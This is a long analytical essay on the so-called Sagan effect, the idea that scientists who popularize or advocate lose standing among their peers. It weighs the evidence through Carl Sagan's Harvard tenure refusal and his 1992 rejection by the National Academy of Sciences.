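# The Sagan effect: whether scientists who popularize and advocate lose standing among their peers

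## What the Sagan effect is and how scientists judge one another

Carl Sagan (1934–1996), an American astronomer at Cornell University, was the best-known public scientist of his era. Colleagues knew him for his research on the planets, which helped explain why Venus is so hot. He and James Pollack also proposed that wind-blown dust causes the seasonal changes on the surface of Mars, which spacecraft later confirmed (Skeptical Inquirer, 2007). The public knew him from *The Tonight Show*, a late-night talk show, and *Cosmos*, a thirteen-part 1980 television series that reached viewers in sixty countries. Harvard University refused him tenure in the 1960s, and the US National Academy of Sciences rejected him as a member in 1992.

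Many people have blamed both refusals on his fame. They attribute them to what they call the Sagan effect, the belief among researchers that the more famous a scientist is, the weaker the scientist's research must be, and the loss of standing among colleagues that follows. Shermer (2002), in *This View of Science*, described the belief as the thought that celebrity is "inversely proportional to the quantity and quality of real science being done". The belief is presumably looser than a strict proportion, and it comes in two versions, both of which appear in *Overcoming the Barriers to Greater Public Engagement*. In one, scientists turn to the public because their research is already below par. In the other, outside activities harm their research by taking up their time, so they publish less.

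### Where the name comes from

The phrase "Sagan effect" seems to have reached print only after Sagan's death. *Life cycle of a star* (Marsh, 2019), a history of how Sagan's reputation spread, traces it to *Worlds Apart* (Hartz and Chappell, 1997), a report by the television journalist Jim Hartz and the physicist Rick Chappell. The First Amendment Center in Nashville had hired them to study the poor relations between scientists and the press, and they drew on interviews with some 1,400 researchers and journalists. The phrase is unlikely to have been the report's main point, since *Science and the Media*, Suplee's review for fellow science writers, covers the report's conclusions and recommendations without mentioning it.

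Shermer, a historian of science who published an article on Sagan's career in 1999, probably did more to establish the term's meaning. Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues studied thousands of French researchers in *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically* (2008). They credited the definition to Hartz and Chappell, but their wording matches Shermer's 2002 sentence almost exactly. On this evidence, the name comes from the 1997 report, but the common definition may be Shermer's. Marsh gives no earlier use, though astronomers may well have used the term in conversation before it appeared in print.

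The idea that publicity harms scientists' standing is older than the term "Sagan effect". Rae Goodell wrote her doctorate on "visible scientists" and published a book of that title in 1975, with Sagan among its subjects. She concluded that scientists lose stature among their peers when they seek public attention, or even accept it. In *Can You Promote Science Without Losing Respect?* (1997), Gwynne warned young academics that if they proved good at popularizing, their peers might regard them as "shallow scientists". In *How stupid has science been?*, Caplan (2025) argued that American science is partly to blame for its current political troubles because it has disparaged the people who speak to the public on its behalf.

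### Three claims under one name

Later writers have used the phrase to mean different things. Fahy, in *Carl Sagan, and the Rise of the ‘Celebrity Scientist’*, defines the effect as a perception among researchers, as does the neuroscientist Susana Martinez-Conde, quoted in Shepherd's *The Case for the Science Popularizer* (2024). But in *Scientists Should Speak Out More* (Scientific American, 2016), Martinez-Conde, Stephen Macknik and Devin Powell apply the name to "professional retaliation", which is an action rather than a perception. Fahy also writes that "the Sagan Effect, for Sagan, was false", because Sagan published about a paper a month. This changes the meaning again, since Sagan's output shows that colleagues who thought him a poor researcher were wrong about how much he published, but not that they didn't hold that opinion.

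Three claims need separating:

- The opinion claim: scientists think less of colleagues who are visible to the public.
- The research claim: visible scientists do less research than others, or worse research.
- The career claim: visible scientists lose jobs, promotions, grants or honours because they are visible.

Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose three astronomers each present a television series. Ana's colleagues come to think less of her as a scientist, but she publishes as much as before, and just as well. The promotion committee considers only papers and grants, and promotes her on schedule. Only the opinion claim is true of her. Ben's series takes a day a week from his research, so he publishes two papers a year when he would have published three. His colleagues think as well of him as ever, and the university, pleased with the publicity, promotes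 him. Only the research claim is true of him. Chloe makes time for filming by giving up committee work, so her research doesn't suffer, and her colleagues admire both the research and the series. But the university requires committee service for promotion, so she isn't promoted. Only the career claim is true of her.

Two real scientists have been in a position roughly similar to Ana's. Martinez-Conde reports that the head of her department at a previous institution complained, in an annual review, that her popular writing had overshadowed her "stellar" academic output that year. Macknik was told in official comments on a grant application to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, that he did too much science communication. Both say that their careers did not suffer overall. This is their own account, and they cannot know what they might have won without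 the popular work, but it fits the opinion claim but not the career claim.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Counts of papers and citations are relevant to the research claim, and promotion records are relevant to the career claim. Neither shows what colleagues think. Finding that out requires asking them, or having them judge the same work under a famous and an obscure name. *Overcoming the Barriers to Greater Public Engagement* calls the term "Sagan effect" "something of a misnomer" because Sagan published so much. It would be a misnomer if it referred to the research claim. For the opinion claim, a productive scientist is a better namesake than an unproductive one, because a short publication list can't explain his colleagues' low opinion of him.

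### How scientists earn standing, and why so much of it is secret

Peer standing is how highly other scientists rate a researcher. It is separate from her public credibility, which is how far people outside the field believe her. Fahy describes the traditional account of how scientists earn peer standing, which he takes from Robert K. Merton, a founder of the sociology of science. A researcher publishes, peers check the work and find it sound, and she gains recognition. More and better research brings more recognition, up to the Nobel Prize. On this account, reputation forms wholly inside science. Sagan and the other visible scientists of the 1960s and 1970s broke this pattern because part of their reputation came from outside science, from how well they spoke and how interesting they were as people.

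Scientists judge one another at several stages. In peer review, journal editors send a manuscript to a few specialists, who advise whether to publish it. Funding bodies ask similar specialists to rate grant proposals. When a university decides whether to give someone tenure, a permanent post, it commonly collects confidential letters from experts elsewhere, and then its own professors vote. Academies are more closed, because existing members elect the new ones. Shepherd, an atmospheric scientist and member of the National Academy of Sciences, describes peer-reviewed papers and research funding as the currency of the system and the main factor in any tenure decision.

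Most of these judges work in private, because a reviewer who has to sign a harsh report on a powerful colleague may soften it. As a result, researchers who are penalized for fame seldom see it happen. Frans de Waal, a primatologist and popular author, told *Scientific American* that "a lot of this happens behind your back" and that he usually hears of colleagues' complaints through friends. The physicist Sean Carroll, whom Shepherd quotes, has passed on a remark by someone who was glad his department had not hired a certain Dr. X, because Dr. X was too often in the *New York Times* and too seldom in the laboratory.

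Even a researcher who sees the reviewers' comments may not learn whether fame decided the outcome. The Scientific American article describes a scientist, under the pseudonym Roger Smith, whose discovery brought him press coverage, invitations and a widely viewed online talk. Funders then began to reject his applications, and anonymous reviewers wrote of his "overexposed" work. Smith declined a second talk and closed his laboratory to reporters. The comments are good evidence that some reviewers held his fame against him, but they don't show whether his proposals would otherwise have been funded, since most proposals fail when money is scarce.

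An invented example shows how large this difficulty is. Suppose that a funder supports one proposal in five and that a popular scientist loses four competitions in a row. Without prejudice, the chance of this is 41 percent (0.8 multiplied by itself four times). If reviewers' dislike of her fame cut her chance of success from 20 percent to 15, a heavy penalty, the chance of four losses in a row would rise only to 52 percent. Her losses are therefore weak evidence of prejudice. To tell a 15 percent success rate from a 20 percent one, by the usual statistical conventions, an investigator would need the results of roughly 900 proposals from popular scientists and as many from comparable colleagues. Secrecy can therefore keep some scientists from learning that they were penalized and lead others to blame their fame for a rejection that would have come anyway.

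A penalty also differs from the lack of a reward. In interviews for *How Academic Biologists and Physicists View Science Outreach*, scientists said that outreach brings them little reward, especially when they come up for tenure, and 19 percent suggested that universities should give it more recognition. If a committee simply ignores popular work, a scientist who spends a month on a popular book loses only a month of research. If the Sagan effect is real, the committee also prefers the less famous of two scientists with equal research records.

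### Measuring research: the h-index

Investigators who want to hold research records equal usually measure them with the h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that she has h papers with at least h citations each. For example, a scientist whose seven papers have 40, 18, 9, 6, 5, 3 and 0 citations has an h-index of 5, because five of her papers have at least five citations each, but she does not have six with at least six. Her h-index would still be 5 if her best paper had 4,000 citations instead of 40, so it depends more on how many well-cited papers she has than on the success of any one of them.

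The h-index also can only rise with time, since papers keep collecting citations. The annual h-index corrects for this by dividing h by the length of the career in years. If the scientist with an h-index of 5 has worked for ten years, her annual h-index is 0.5. A colleague with an h-index of 15 after thirty years has the same annual figure, though the plain index is three times as high. Researchers in senior posts tend to do more popularizing, so a comparison on the plain index would favor popularizers simply because they are older.

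Jensen and colleagues used the annual index for researchers at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, where about one in six scored above 1. They warn that the index is imperfect because its average falls somewhat with age. It also varies by field. Among CNRS researchers who did no popularizing, the average was 0.75 in the life sciences and 0.50 in engineering, so a sound comparison is between researchers in the same field.

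The h-index has another weakness, which matters more for the Sagan effect. Other scientists may cite a popularizer less because they look down on her, or more because they have seen her in the newspaper. Jensen and colleagues raise the possibility that some people are simply good at selling their work to both journalists and other researchers. A high h-index is therefore evidence of good research, but it also partly reflects the fame that it is supposed to help us discount.

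### Explaining science and urging action

So far "visible" has covered two activities that colleagues may judge differently. Popularization is explaining science to people outside the field, through talks, books, the press, television or social media. Advocacy is publicly urging a policy, a political position or collective action. A seismologist who explains on the radio how faults slip is popularizing, and when she adds that the city must tighten its building code, she is advocating.

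Jensen and colleagues, following the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner, accept that there is no clear point where technical papers give way to popular science. They counted popularization from researchers' own reports of activities aimed at a wide, non-specialist public, such as public lectures, school visits and newspaper interviews. Over three years, 53 percent of CNRS researchers reported no such activities, 43 percent reported fewer than ten and 4 percent reported more. Colleagues who never notice a researcher giving two school talks a year may still resent a television star like Carl Sagan.

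The distinction between explaining and advocating matters because peers object to them for different reasons. Critics of a popularizer doubt her diligence and think she would rather be on television than at work. An advocate's critics may grant that she works hard but still suspect that her politics have biased her reading of the evidence. Sagan was open to both objections, since *Cosmos* explained astronomy and the fame it brought him gave him a platform for his campaign against nuclear weapons. Marsh lists his political activism separately from his skill as a popularizer, his perceived arrogance and the disputed merit of his research, all of which his colleagues discussed. Statistics on outreach rarely separate explanation from advocacy. In the CNRS count, for example, a newspaper interview is one activity whether a seismologist used it to explain faults or to argue about the building code.

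## Three views of the penalty: prejudice, fair judgement or exaggeration

People who agree that some astronomers looked down on Sagan disagree about whether those astronomers were unfair and how many other scientists have been treated the same way. On the prejudice view, scientists punish visible colleagues who have done nothing to deserve it. On the fair-judgement view, peers are right to judge a researcher on research alone, and they have some reason to be wary of a colleague who courts publicity. On the exaggeration view, there is little penalty, and people believe in one mostly because of Sagan's case. Few writers hold any of these views without qualification, and some of the best evidence for one view comes from people who hold another.

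### Prejudice

Jared Diamond made the fullest case that the penalty is real and undeserved. His essay *Kinship With The Stars* was published a few months after Sagan's death. Diamond is a biologist, a popular writer and a member of the academy that rejected Sagan. His most original explanation is that scientists resent the style of popular writing. Researchers learn to write for one another impersonally, with every qualification and no vivid language, because vivid language suggests that the author wants to win by eloquence instead of evidence. Magazine articles need the opposite style. A scientist who has spent decades avoiding that style is angry to see a colleague win applause with it, however good the colleague's research is.

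Diamond also blames jealousy, and he quotes Sagan on it. Sagan thought that someone who devotes his life to the fine details of the molybdenum atom, and whose work only three other people read, will naturally resent the reporters who crowd around Sagan for his latest thoughts on extraterrestrial life. Many of the popularizers whom Martinez-Conde and her co-authors interviewed for Scientific American also suspected jealousy. Jealousy is hard to prove, since few people admit to it, and popularizers have a motive to prefer it to other explanations for their colleagues' criticism.

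Scientists can also disapprove of popular work without envy. Martinez-Conde and her co-authors trace part of the hostility to an ideal from the 1600s, when many men of science followed the example of Isaac Newton, who never married and devoted himself entirely to physics and mathematics. Scientists now marry and have children, but many graduate advisers still expect devotion to the laboratory, so having a hobby or joining a public debate can count against a researcher. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told them that he is a celebrity in South Korea, where he grew up, but avoids outside activities in the United States because academics assume that anyone who is always on television is not a true researcher.

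Those who defend such attitudes usually say that popular work takes time from research. Robert Sapolsky, a Stanford neuroscientist whom Caplan quotes, makes the good point that every professor spends hours on other things. Most of his peers spend them on committees, running programs or editing journals, and he would rather spend his writing. If lost time were the real objection, journal editors would lose standing too, but colleagues conclude only about the writer that he "can't possibly be doing serious science anymore". Sapolsky calls this being "Saganized".

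Diamond thinks the prejudice creates some of the evidence that seems to support it. Scientists assume that a colleague who turns to the public is "all washed up", and he concedes that popularizers tend to be older. But he says this is because young scientists fear for their careers and wait. If only people past their busiest years dare to write for the public, their colleagues will see that popularizers publish less research than younger scientists and wrongly conclude that popular writing is a sign of decline.

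In Skeptic's *The Measure of a Life*, his 1999 article on Sagan, Shermer attacked the underlying assumption, a "crude binary taxonomy" in which a person is either a scientist or a popularizer and never both. Opponents can use the popularizer label against a scientist. According to Caplan, critics of the evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould regularly called him a mere popularizer during the disputes over IQ testing and sociobiology, the study of the evolutionary basis of social behavior. But Diamond cites Gould as a popularizer whom his field accepted or even admired. Both may be right, if most biologists were happy with Gould's essays and only those who already disagreed with him used them against him.

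Holders of this view add that the prejudice harms the public. Diamond points out that voters and officials who know little science decide what to do about nuclear reactors and environmental toxins, and how much money research receives. Caplan argued in 2025 that few scientists learned to speak to the public because their colleagues, out of what he calls "unwarranted, misguided snobbery", scorned the few who did. As a result, he writes, many Americans never hear from a scientist but hear from plenty of frauds, and few people outside science defended it when the federal government began to cut research and impose ideological oversight.

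The last step of Caplan's argument is the weakest. He cites a fall in trust in science among American conservatives since the 1980s as evidence of lost support. A shortage of scientists in public life would presumably lower trust across the political spectrum, and the 1980s began with *Cosmos*, one of the most popular series American public television had shown. Political causes seem more likely to explain a decline on one side. But his narrower claim, that science loses good communicators when scientists disparage them, could be true even if he is wrong about politics.

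### Fair judgement

In *Promoting Science*, a 1997 letter to *The Scientist*, the chemist F. A. Cotton objected to the impression that Gwynne's article had given of the academy. Cotton, a member for more than thirty years, doubted that any member would deny that Sagan's popular work was "brilliant and enormously valuable". He wrote that the academy had given Sagan its Public Welfare Medal for this work, and that the medal was a different honor from membership but equally prestigious. If membership rewards research and the medal rewards service to the public, a scientist can fairly receive the medal but not membership.

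This answers the complaint that the academy ignored what Sagan did best, but not Diamond's complaint that members held it against him. Cotton's distinction clears the academy only if the members who voted against Sagan ignored his fame when they assessed his research. Membership also gives a person a part in the academy's advice to the US government on science policy and in choosing future members, which a medal does not.

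The fair-judgement view rests on Merton's account of how research earns recognition. Merton (1942) argues in *The Normative Structure of Science* that a discovery belongs to everyone and the discoverer keeps only recognition, roughly in proportion to the importance of the work. Celebrity upsets that proportion because it comes from people who can't judge how important the work is.

Merton also asked why fraud is so rare in science. He saw no evidence that scientists are more honest than other people. He thought fraud was rare because scientists answer to fellow experts who can check their results, while doctors and lawyers serve clients who can't check theirs. He warned that scientists gain an incentive to evade the rules when their relation with laymen becomes the most important one. A scientist with a television series has an audience of millions of laymen, and what she says on a talk show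 reaches them before any specialist has examined it. On this reasoning, colleagues who distrust her are doing their part of the checking that makes science reliable.

Even a careful popularizer has to say things that a journal's reviewers would question. The Dutch psychologist Stefan Van der Stigchel (2023) explains that when he tells the public how mindfulness may improve attention, he knows the evidence is not solid and the practice does not work equally well for everyone. He can't include every caveat without losing his audience.

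Merton is an awkward authority for this view, however. His warnings concerned pseudo-science and totalitarian spokesmen's claims about race, not astronomers explaining results that had already passed peer review. He also held that scientists must judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it, and that only lack of competence should bar anyone from a scientific career. A reviewer who marks down a proposal because its author is on television breaks both rules. Merton also opens the essay by observing that attacks on science had made the ivory tower untenable and forced scientists to justify their work to everyone else, which is close to Caplan's position.

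In *How To Get Tenure at a Major Research University*, which he wrote in 2011 after being refused tenure himself, Sean Carroll says that the best research universities care only about research. He declines to say whether they should. He rejects the idea that professors are jealous of a famous colleague, and thinks they suspect her of caring more about publicity than about research. Some of his other advice supports this explanation over envy, because it warns against work that is unlikely to make anyone famous. He tells junior physicists not to write a textbook. He also warns them against publishing a few papers in a second specialty, because it suggests that their interests may wander.

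Lost time doesn't fully explain the penalty either, since Carroll counts skydiving and playing the guitar as safe hobbies but writing novels or a blog as suspicious. An activity matters for what it suggests about someone's future work. Carroll writes that universities "hire on hope, and fire on fear". A department that grants tenure is committing itself to someone for about three decades, and its great fear is that she will stop producing.

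A small difference between groups can produce a large penalty for individuals. Suppose that 10 in 100 ordinary researchers stop producing after tenure, against 15 in 100 popularizers whose records are equally good when the committee meets. With one post and two equal candidates, one from each group, a committee that wants to minimize its risk will always choose the ordinary researcher, even though 85 of the 100 popularizers would have gone on working well. The committee's reasoning is sound if the difference exists, but mistaken if it doesn't. The fair-judgement view therefore depends heavily on an empirical question, whether popularizers are more likely to stop producing after tenure.

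Many senior scientists tell junior ones to put off popular work until they have tenure. Martinez-Conde and her co-authors expected the successful popularizers they surveyed to encourage younger colleagues, but some urged caution. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the Nobel prize for economics in 2002 and published *Thinking, Fast and Slow* in 2011, told them that fame should come from scientific publications, and that an assistant professor who writes for a general audience will probably be refused tenure as "not serious". Daniel Gilbert, a Harvard psychologist and the author of *Stumbling on Happiness*, began popular writing in 2000, when he was already a full professor, and would not advise anyone without tenure to do it. Mentors Van der Stigchel respected also warned him against popular writing.

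This advice supports the fair-judgement view less than it may appear to. Kahneman does defend a norm, that discovery should come before fame, but Gilbert's advice is only prudent, and someone who thought the penalty a disgrace could give the same advice. Reserving public life for senior scientists also excludes women and members of minorities disproportionately, because they are scarcer in senior posts. Yet according to the astronomer Lucianne Walkowicz, some minority academics face intense pressure from their institutions to do public work, whether or not they want to. A junior scientist in that position is under pressure from her university to appear in public while her mentors advise against it.

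### Exaggeration

Hardly anyone defends the exaggeration view outright, so the case for it has to be assembled from several sources. It starts with Sagan himself, who is a poor test of what fame does to a scientist because his manner, politics and research also divided his colleagues. Even some people who liked him had doubts about his research. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who often defended him, told a biographer that Sagan seemed less than "solid" because he moved between topics and never built a body of work on any one of them. That is close to the wandering that Carroll warns against, and it would have hurt an unknown astronomer too.

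Diamond himself reports that Sagan told a meeting at the academy that other scientists had criticized him but the disadvantages had mostly not been serious. Sagan's audience included members of the academy, which had rejected him, so he may have been polite. He was also a full professor at Cornell, and an assistant professor might have suffered more from the same criticism.

Diamond also concedes that the hostility varies widely. In his experience, evolutionary biology and medicine accept popularizers readily, while chemistry, mathematics and astronomy do not. Scientists who display their own personality, as Sagan did, fare worse than those who keep to the discoveries, such as Richard Dawkins. Those who address the whole public attract more criticism than those who write mainly for university students, such as Richard Feynman. If this is right, most popularizers have little to fear, and colleagues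 object to a particular way of being famous. Even astronomy may have changed since Diamond wrote. Entradas and Bauer (2019), in *Bustling public communication by astronomers around the world*, describe a profession with a long tradition of outreach, though they also list the "Carl Sagan effect" among the barriers found in earlier research.

Some historical cases contrast with Sagan's. Piel (2019), in *Complicating the Story of Popular Science*, follows the early career of John Maynard Smith, a British biologist who later brought game theory into the study of evolution. Journals had rejected several of his early papers, partly because biologists were uneasy with mathematics. In 1953 a popular Penguin series published his article "Birds as aeroplanes" with its equations. His popular book *The Theory of Evolution* followed in 1958, well before the work that made him eminent, and in 1965 he became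 the founding dean of biological sciences at the University of Sussex. Piel concludes that popularizing did not damage his career, and her account suggests that it gave him an outlet when he most needed one.

One success is no stronger evidence than one rejection, but Piel also draws on the historian Peter Bowler, who studied British scientists in the early twentieth century. Bowler found that colleagues derided scientists who wrote for the daily press, such as Maynard Smith's mentor J. B. S. Haldane, but that most welcomed serious educational writing if it left plenty of time for research. That condition fits the fair-judgement view, so his finding is stronger evidence against a general prejudice than against the existence of any penalty.

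The exaggeration view also holds that times have changed. Martinez-Conde and her co-authors believe that the penalty persists but describe signs that it is weakening. The National Science Foundation, a major US funder of research, judges proposals partly on their "broader impacts", which include telling the public about the results. Jaap de Roode, a biologist at Emory University, told his department about his outreach at a midterm review and heard that it was good for him and for the university. *They never appear on TV*, a study of how people in South Africa and Germany see visible scientists, treats public engagement as one of many scientists' ordinary duties, and leaves open whether lasting fame is common or confined to a few people such as Einstein and Sagan. If only a few become famous, even a severe penalty on fame would not affect most scientists who talk to the public. In 2024 the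 National Academies, the parent body of the academy that turned Sagan down, published Shepherd's case for popularizers.

Some people go further and say that visibility now helps a career. *A critical evaluation of science outreach via social media* found this to be the most common reason scientists give, in informal discussion, for taking part. It cautions that they tend to confuse the benefits of reaching the public with those of connecting with other researchers on social media. Chris Gunter, another scientist at Emory, told Scientific American that a paper of hers in *Nature* began as a discussion on Twitter. That discussion was probably with other researchers, in which case her experience is weak evidence for the value of talking to the public.

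Even an exaggerated story about the penalty can do harm. Diamond says that virtually every American scientist learned of Sagan's rejection and could see what it implied for anyone tempted to imitate him. If so, junior scientists may keep quiet for fear of a penalty that few of them would ever face, and because they keep quiet, few find out that the fear is exaggerated. The remedy would then differ from the one Diamond wants, because a university whose committees are already fair mainly needs to convince its junior staff that they are, rather than reform the committees.

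### What each view predicts

The views give different answers to four questions that evidence can address.

| Question | Prejudice | Fair judgement | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the academy reject Sagan? | Members resented his fame and discounted good research | Members found his research too slight or too scattered, and honored his popular work separately | His manner, his politics and doubts about his research came together in an unusual case |
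| Is popularizers' research worse? | No | Yes, on average, because popular work takes time and attention | No, or too little to notice |
| Do careers suffer? | Yes, even when the research is equal | Only as far as research suffers, or as committees have good reason to expect that it will | Seldom, and visibility often helps |
| Is advocacy treated differently? | Yes, because political dislike adds to envy | Yes, because advocates often claim authority outside their expertise | Yes, and people mistake reactions to politics for a penalty on popularizing |

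A finding that popularizers do good research would fit both the prejudice view and the exaggeration view, so it would not show which is right. It might not even refute the claim that popular work takes time away from research. If the most energetic scientists are the ones who take on popular work, they could publish more than their colleagues but less than they would have published otherwise.

Careers offer a better test, but only at some stages. If popularizers won tenure less often than colleagues with equal records, the cause could be prejudice or a reasonable forecast by Carroll's anxious committee. To tell which, an investigator would also need to know whether popularizers who get tenure produce less research afterwards. Election to an academy is easier to interpret because it honors work already done and requires no forecast. A penalty there for popularizers with equal research would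 be much harder to defend as fair.

The predictions about advocacy are partly inference, because most of these writers discuss popularizers in general. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, states the fair-judgement case best. It describes scientists abusing their authority by pronouncing on matters outside their expertise to a lay audience, which believes them because it can't tell where the expertise ends. If this is what peers dislike, they should object to it as strongly in allies as in opponents, and if they object only to opponents, the dislike is political. The test is hard to apply, because the interviewees had trouble saying where one field of expertise ends and another begins, and a critic who sincerely cares about overreach may still notice it mainly in people he disagrees with.

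## Why the National Academy of Sciences rejected Carl Sagan in 1992

The National Academy of Sciences keeps its elections secret, so outsiders know about Sagan's rejection only from members who talked to the press, his friends, and a few scientists who later wrote about it. These sources agree on most of what happened but disagree about the reasons, and hardly any of them claim to have been present.

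### How the academy elects its members

*A Look Inside NAS Election Process*, which Mervis wrote for *The Scientist* in the 1980s, describes the early stages of election to the academy. The academy divides science into five classes and gives each a share of the 60 places it can fill in a year. A council of 17 members sets the shares, which are "strictly confidential" under the bylaws, and repeated screening removes most nominees. According to Diamond, who is a member, the academy then mails its members a ballot with a long list of the remaining candidates, and the 60 with the most votes go forward to the annual meeting, where members usually accept them all without discussion.

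Members at the meeting can also challenge a single candidate, who then needs the support of at least two-thirds of those present and voting. If 300 members vote, 101 of them can block someone the wider membership has just chosen, but they seldom do. Diamond wrote in 1997 that the academy had elected more than a thousand scientists over two decades. He could remember only one other candidate whom a meeting had rejected, and few who had even faced a challenge.

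### What happened, and who says so

Sagan was 57 when he came up for election. According to Diamond, he survived the screening and finished among the top 60 in the mailed ballot. Opponents then challenged him at the annual meeting, and after a heated debate more than a third of the voters rejected him.

David Morrison, a NASA planetary scientist and former student of Sagan's, is more exact. In *Carl Sagan*, an essay written about three years after Sagan's death, he says that Sagan "barely" received half the votes. Both accounts can be right, since a half is more than a third. By Morrison's figure, Sagan would have needed the support of another sixth of the voters to be elected.

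Morrison names no source for the figure, and in the same passage he wrongly calls Sagan's chief advocate, the origin-of-life chemist Stanley Miller, a "Nobel laureate". He also says that someone blackballed Sagan "in the first voting round", while Diamond says that Sagan won the ballot, though both may be describing the same challenge. In *Carl Sagan*, a later memoir published by the academy, Morrison (2014) says only that the nomination was unsuccessful. "Barely half" is hearsay, but it is probably close to the truth because Morrison worked among people who would have known.

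Diamond missed the meeting and based his account on press reports. Those reports came from members who were angry enough about the result to break the academy's secrecy rule. Members who were content with the result had no reason to leak, so the public story came from Sagan's supporters.

In *Popular & Pilloried*, a tribute to Sagan, Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist at the University of California, Irvine, writes that the academy's astronomers voted for Sagan and that the votes against him came from other fields, notably particle physics. He says these opponents disliked Sagan's public persona, called him arrogant and thought his research was not good enough. Benford attributes this to what "some said" and adds that "rumors flew", so he was probably repeating gossip. But he also says he asked a prominent particle physicist how the vote would go if Sagan were alive and came up again,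 and the physicist answered, "The same."

Gizmodo's *Why Was Carl Sagan Blackballed from the National Academy of Sciences?* reports that one person at the meeting blamed Sagan's television work, saying that colleagues looked down on *Cosmos* as "fluff". This is the closest thing to eyewitness evidence. The witness is anonymous and was guessing at other people's motives, but had heard the debate and so could guess better than most people.

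Cotton, who had been active in the academy's meetings and governance, thought it unfair to blame the members. He supposed that they all valued Sagan's popular work. Even if they did, some could still have assumed that the presenter of *Cosmos* wasn't much of a researcher.

Diamond says that opponents at the meeting spoke mostly about procedure and about Sagan's allegedly deficient research, and he accepts that some of them sincerely thought the research was poor. But the speeches are weak evidence of every opponent's motives, because a member who resented Sagan's fame would probably have raised the same objections rather than admit this in front of colleagues.

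### How many votes fame had to cost him

Fame almost certainly lost Sagan some votes, but it is harder to tell whether it lost him the election. On Morrison's figure, if 100 members had voted, they would have split evenly. Sagan would have needed 67 votes and received 50, so fame decided the election only if at least 17 of those 50 opponents, about a third, would have voted for an obscure astronomer with the same research record.

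Diamond argues that members would not have provisionally elected Sagan in the mailed ballot if his research had been poor. But the people who voted by mail and the people who came to the meeting were different groups, and the ballot is easier to pass, since a candidate can finish in the top 60 even if many members think little of him. The ballot shows that a good number of scientists thought Sagan's research deserved election, but not that two-thirds of those at the meeting would have agreed if he had never appeared on television.

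### Harvard's refusal in 1967

Few people outside astronomy had heard of Sagan when Harvard University refused him tenure, 25 years before the academy's vote. If scientists already had doubts about him then, his fame can't fully explain their later doubts.

Sagan was already somewhat known to the public. *Intelligent Life in the Universe*, written with the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii, came out in 1966 and sold 25,000 copies in hardback. He had also written for *National Geographic* and appeared on television a few times. Morrison believes that some people at Harvard could already see that Sagan wanted a broader role than that of a researcher, and that this contributed to the refusal. But Sagan first appeared on *The Tonight Show* in November 1973, and *Cosmos* came thirteen years after the refusal. If publicity hurt him at Harvard, it was either the little he had already received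 or the prospect of more.

There were other reasons for the rejection. In the academy's memoir, Morrison describes Sagan as a polarizing figure at Harvard. Most students and the audiences at his public lectures admired him, but many of the astronomy professors did not. He was outgoing and interested in subjects outside the usual astronomy curriculum. *The Sagan Files*, a Cornell Alumni Magazine article based on his archive, reports murmurs that exobiology, the study of possible life beyond Earth, had no subject matter.

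Sagan learned of a further reason only in 1973. Harold Urey, a Nobel prize-winning chemist who had been one of his mentors at the University of Chicago, had written him bad references, calling his research wordy, often useless and not to be trusted. The same references hurt Sagan at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which also turned him down. On September 17, 1973, Urey wrote to apologize, saying "I have been completely wrong" and asking for Sagan's friendship. When Urey died in 1981, Sagan wrote a long and admiring obituary, which mentioned that Urey had once blocked an unnamed young scientist's tenure and later asked to be forgiven.

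Urey had criticized Sagan's work earlier, in a letter to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg dated November 9, probably of 1959 or 1960. He called Sagan's paper on the moon "very bad indeed" and said that its conclusions would have fitted into a paragraph and that no well-run journal would accept it. He thought Sagan's paper on Venus was "fairly good" and made points that he had missed himself, though it was also too long. He remembered Sagan coming to his office at Chicago with ideas about life on the planets, which hadn't interested him. He preferred Stanley Miller, who did experiments "instead of talking about them". Thirty years later, Miller was Sagan's chief advocate at the academy.

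Urey also told Lederberg that the academy should not publish the moon paper, but it seems to have done so anyway. *Scientific Papers*, a bibliography on a website devoted to Sagan, lists a 49-page work called "Organic Matter and the Moon" among the academy's publications for 1961. It also shows that Sagan wrote an appendix to one of Urey's articles in *Science* in 1962. Urey therefore advised Harvard against Sagan as someone who had worked with him, rather than as an enemy looking for an excuse.

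Urey had doubts about Sagan before Sagan was famous, so fame can't have caused them. But the same traits may have led to both the doubts and the fame. Urey disliked how readily Sagan talked about ideas he had not tested. Gerard Kuiper, who supervised Sagan's doctorate, wrote in 1963 that some people do best on one large laboratory program and others in "liaison between sciences", and he put Sagan in the second group. Someone who is quick, wide-ranging and happy to speculate will often do well on television and make specialists uneasy. If these traits explain both, Sagan's fame and his colleagues' doubts would have gone together even if no colleague had held his fame against him. This is a selection effect, a correlation that arises because people who do one thing already differed from those who don't.

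Other astronomers liked the traits that Harvard had disliked. Thomas Gold, who was building up astronomy at Cornell University, wanted Sagan and told a doubtful provost that he would never regret the hire. Harvard's refusal was a setback, but within months, in January 1968, Cornell made Sagan an associate professor with tenure. Morrison says that Cornell, unlike Harvard, was looking for people who might become stars.

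### Was his research good enough?

Sagan published a lot, though writers give different totals. In the academy's memoir, Morrison counts more than 300 papers, or about 10 a year. Others give 500 publications, and Fahy says he published a paper a month. Cornell Alumni Magazine describes an archive with drafts of more than 600 research papers. Each total covers the 39 years from his first paper in 1957 to his death in 1996.

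| Total | Papers a year over 39 years |
|---|---|
| 300 papers | 7.7 |
| 500 publications | 12.8 |
| 600 drafts | 15.4 |

Fahy's rate of a paper a month gives 468 papers over 39 years, which roughly matches the total of 500. Morrison's two figures don't quite agree, because ten papers a year would make 390, well above 300.

The rest of the gap probably depends on what people count as a paper, since counting every item gives a much higher total than counting only journal articles. *Scientific Papers* lists 88 items for 1957 to 1967, or eight a year. At least a dozen are abstracts, technical reports or summaries, and eight are chapters in a single book about the exploration of Mars. For 1968 the bibliography includes a document that circulated privately at NASA's request. Some work appears twice, such as a study of the light that Mars reflects, which is listed as a Smithsonian report in 1967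 and as a journal article in 1969.

Even so, Harvard can't have turned Sagan down for publishing too little, though it may have doubted the quality of his work. His bibliography lists 18 items for 1967 alone, five of them in *Nature* or *Science*, the two most prominent general science journals.

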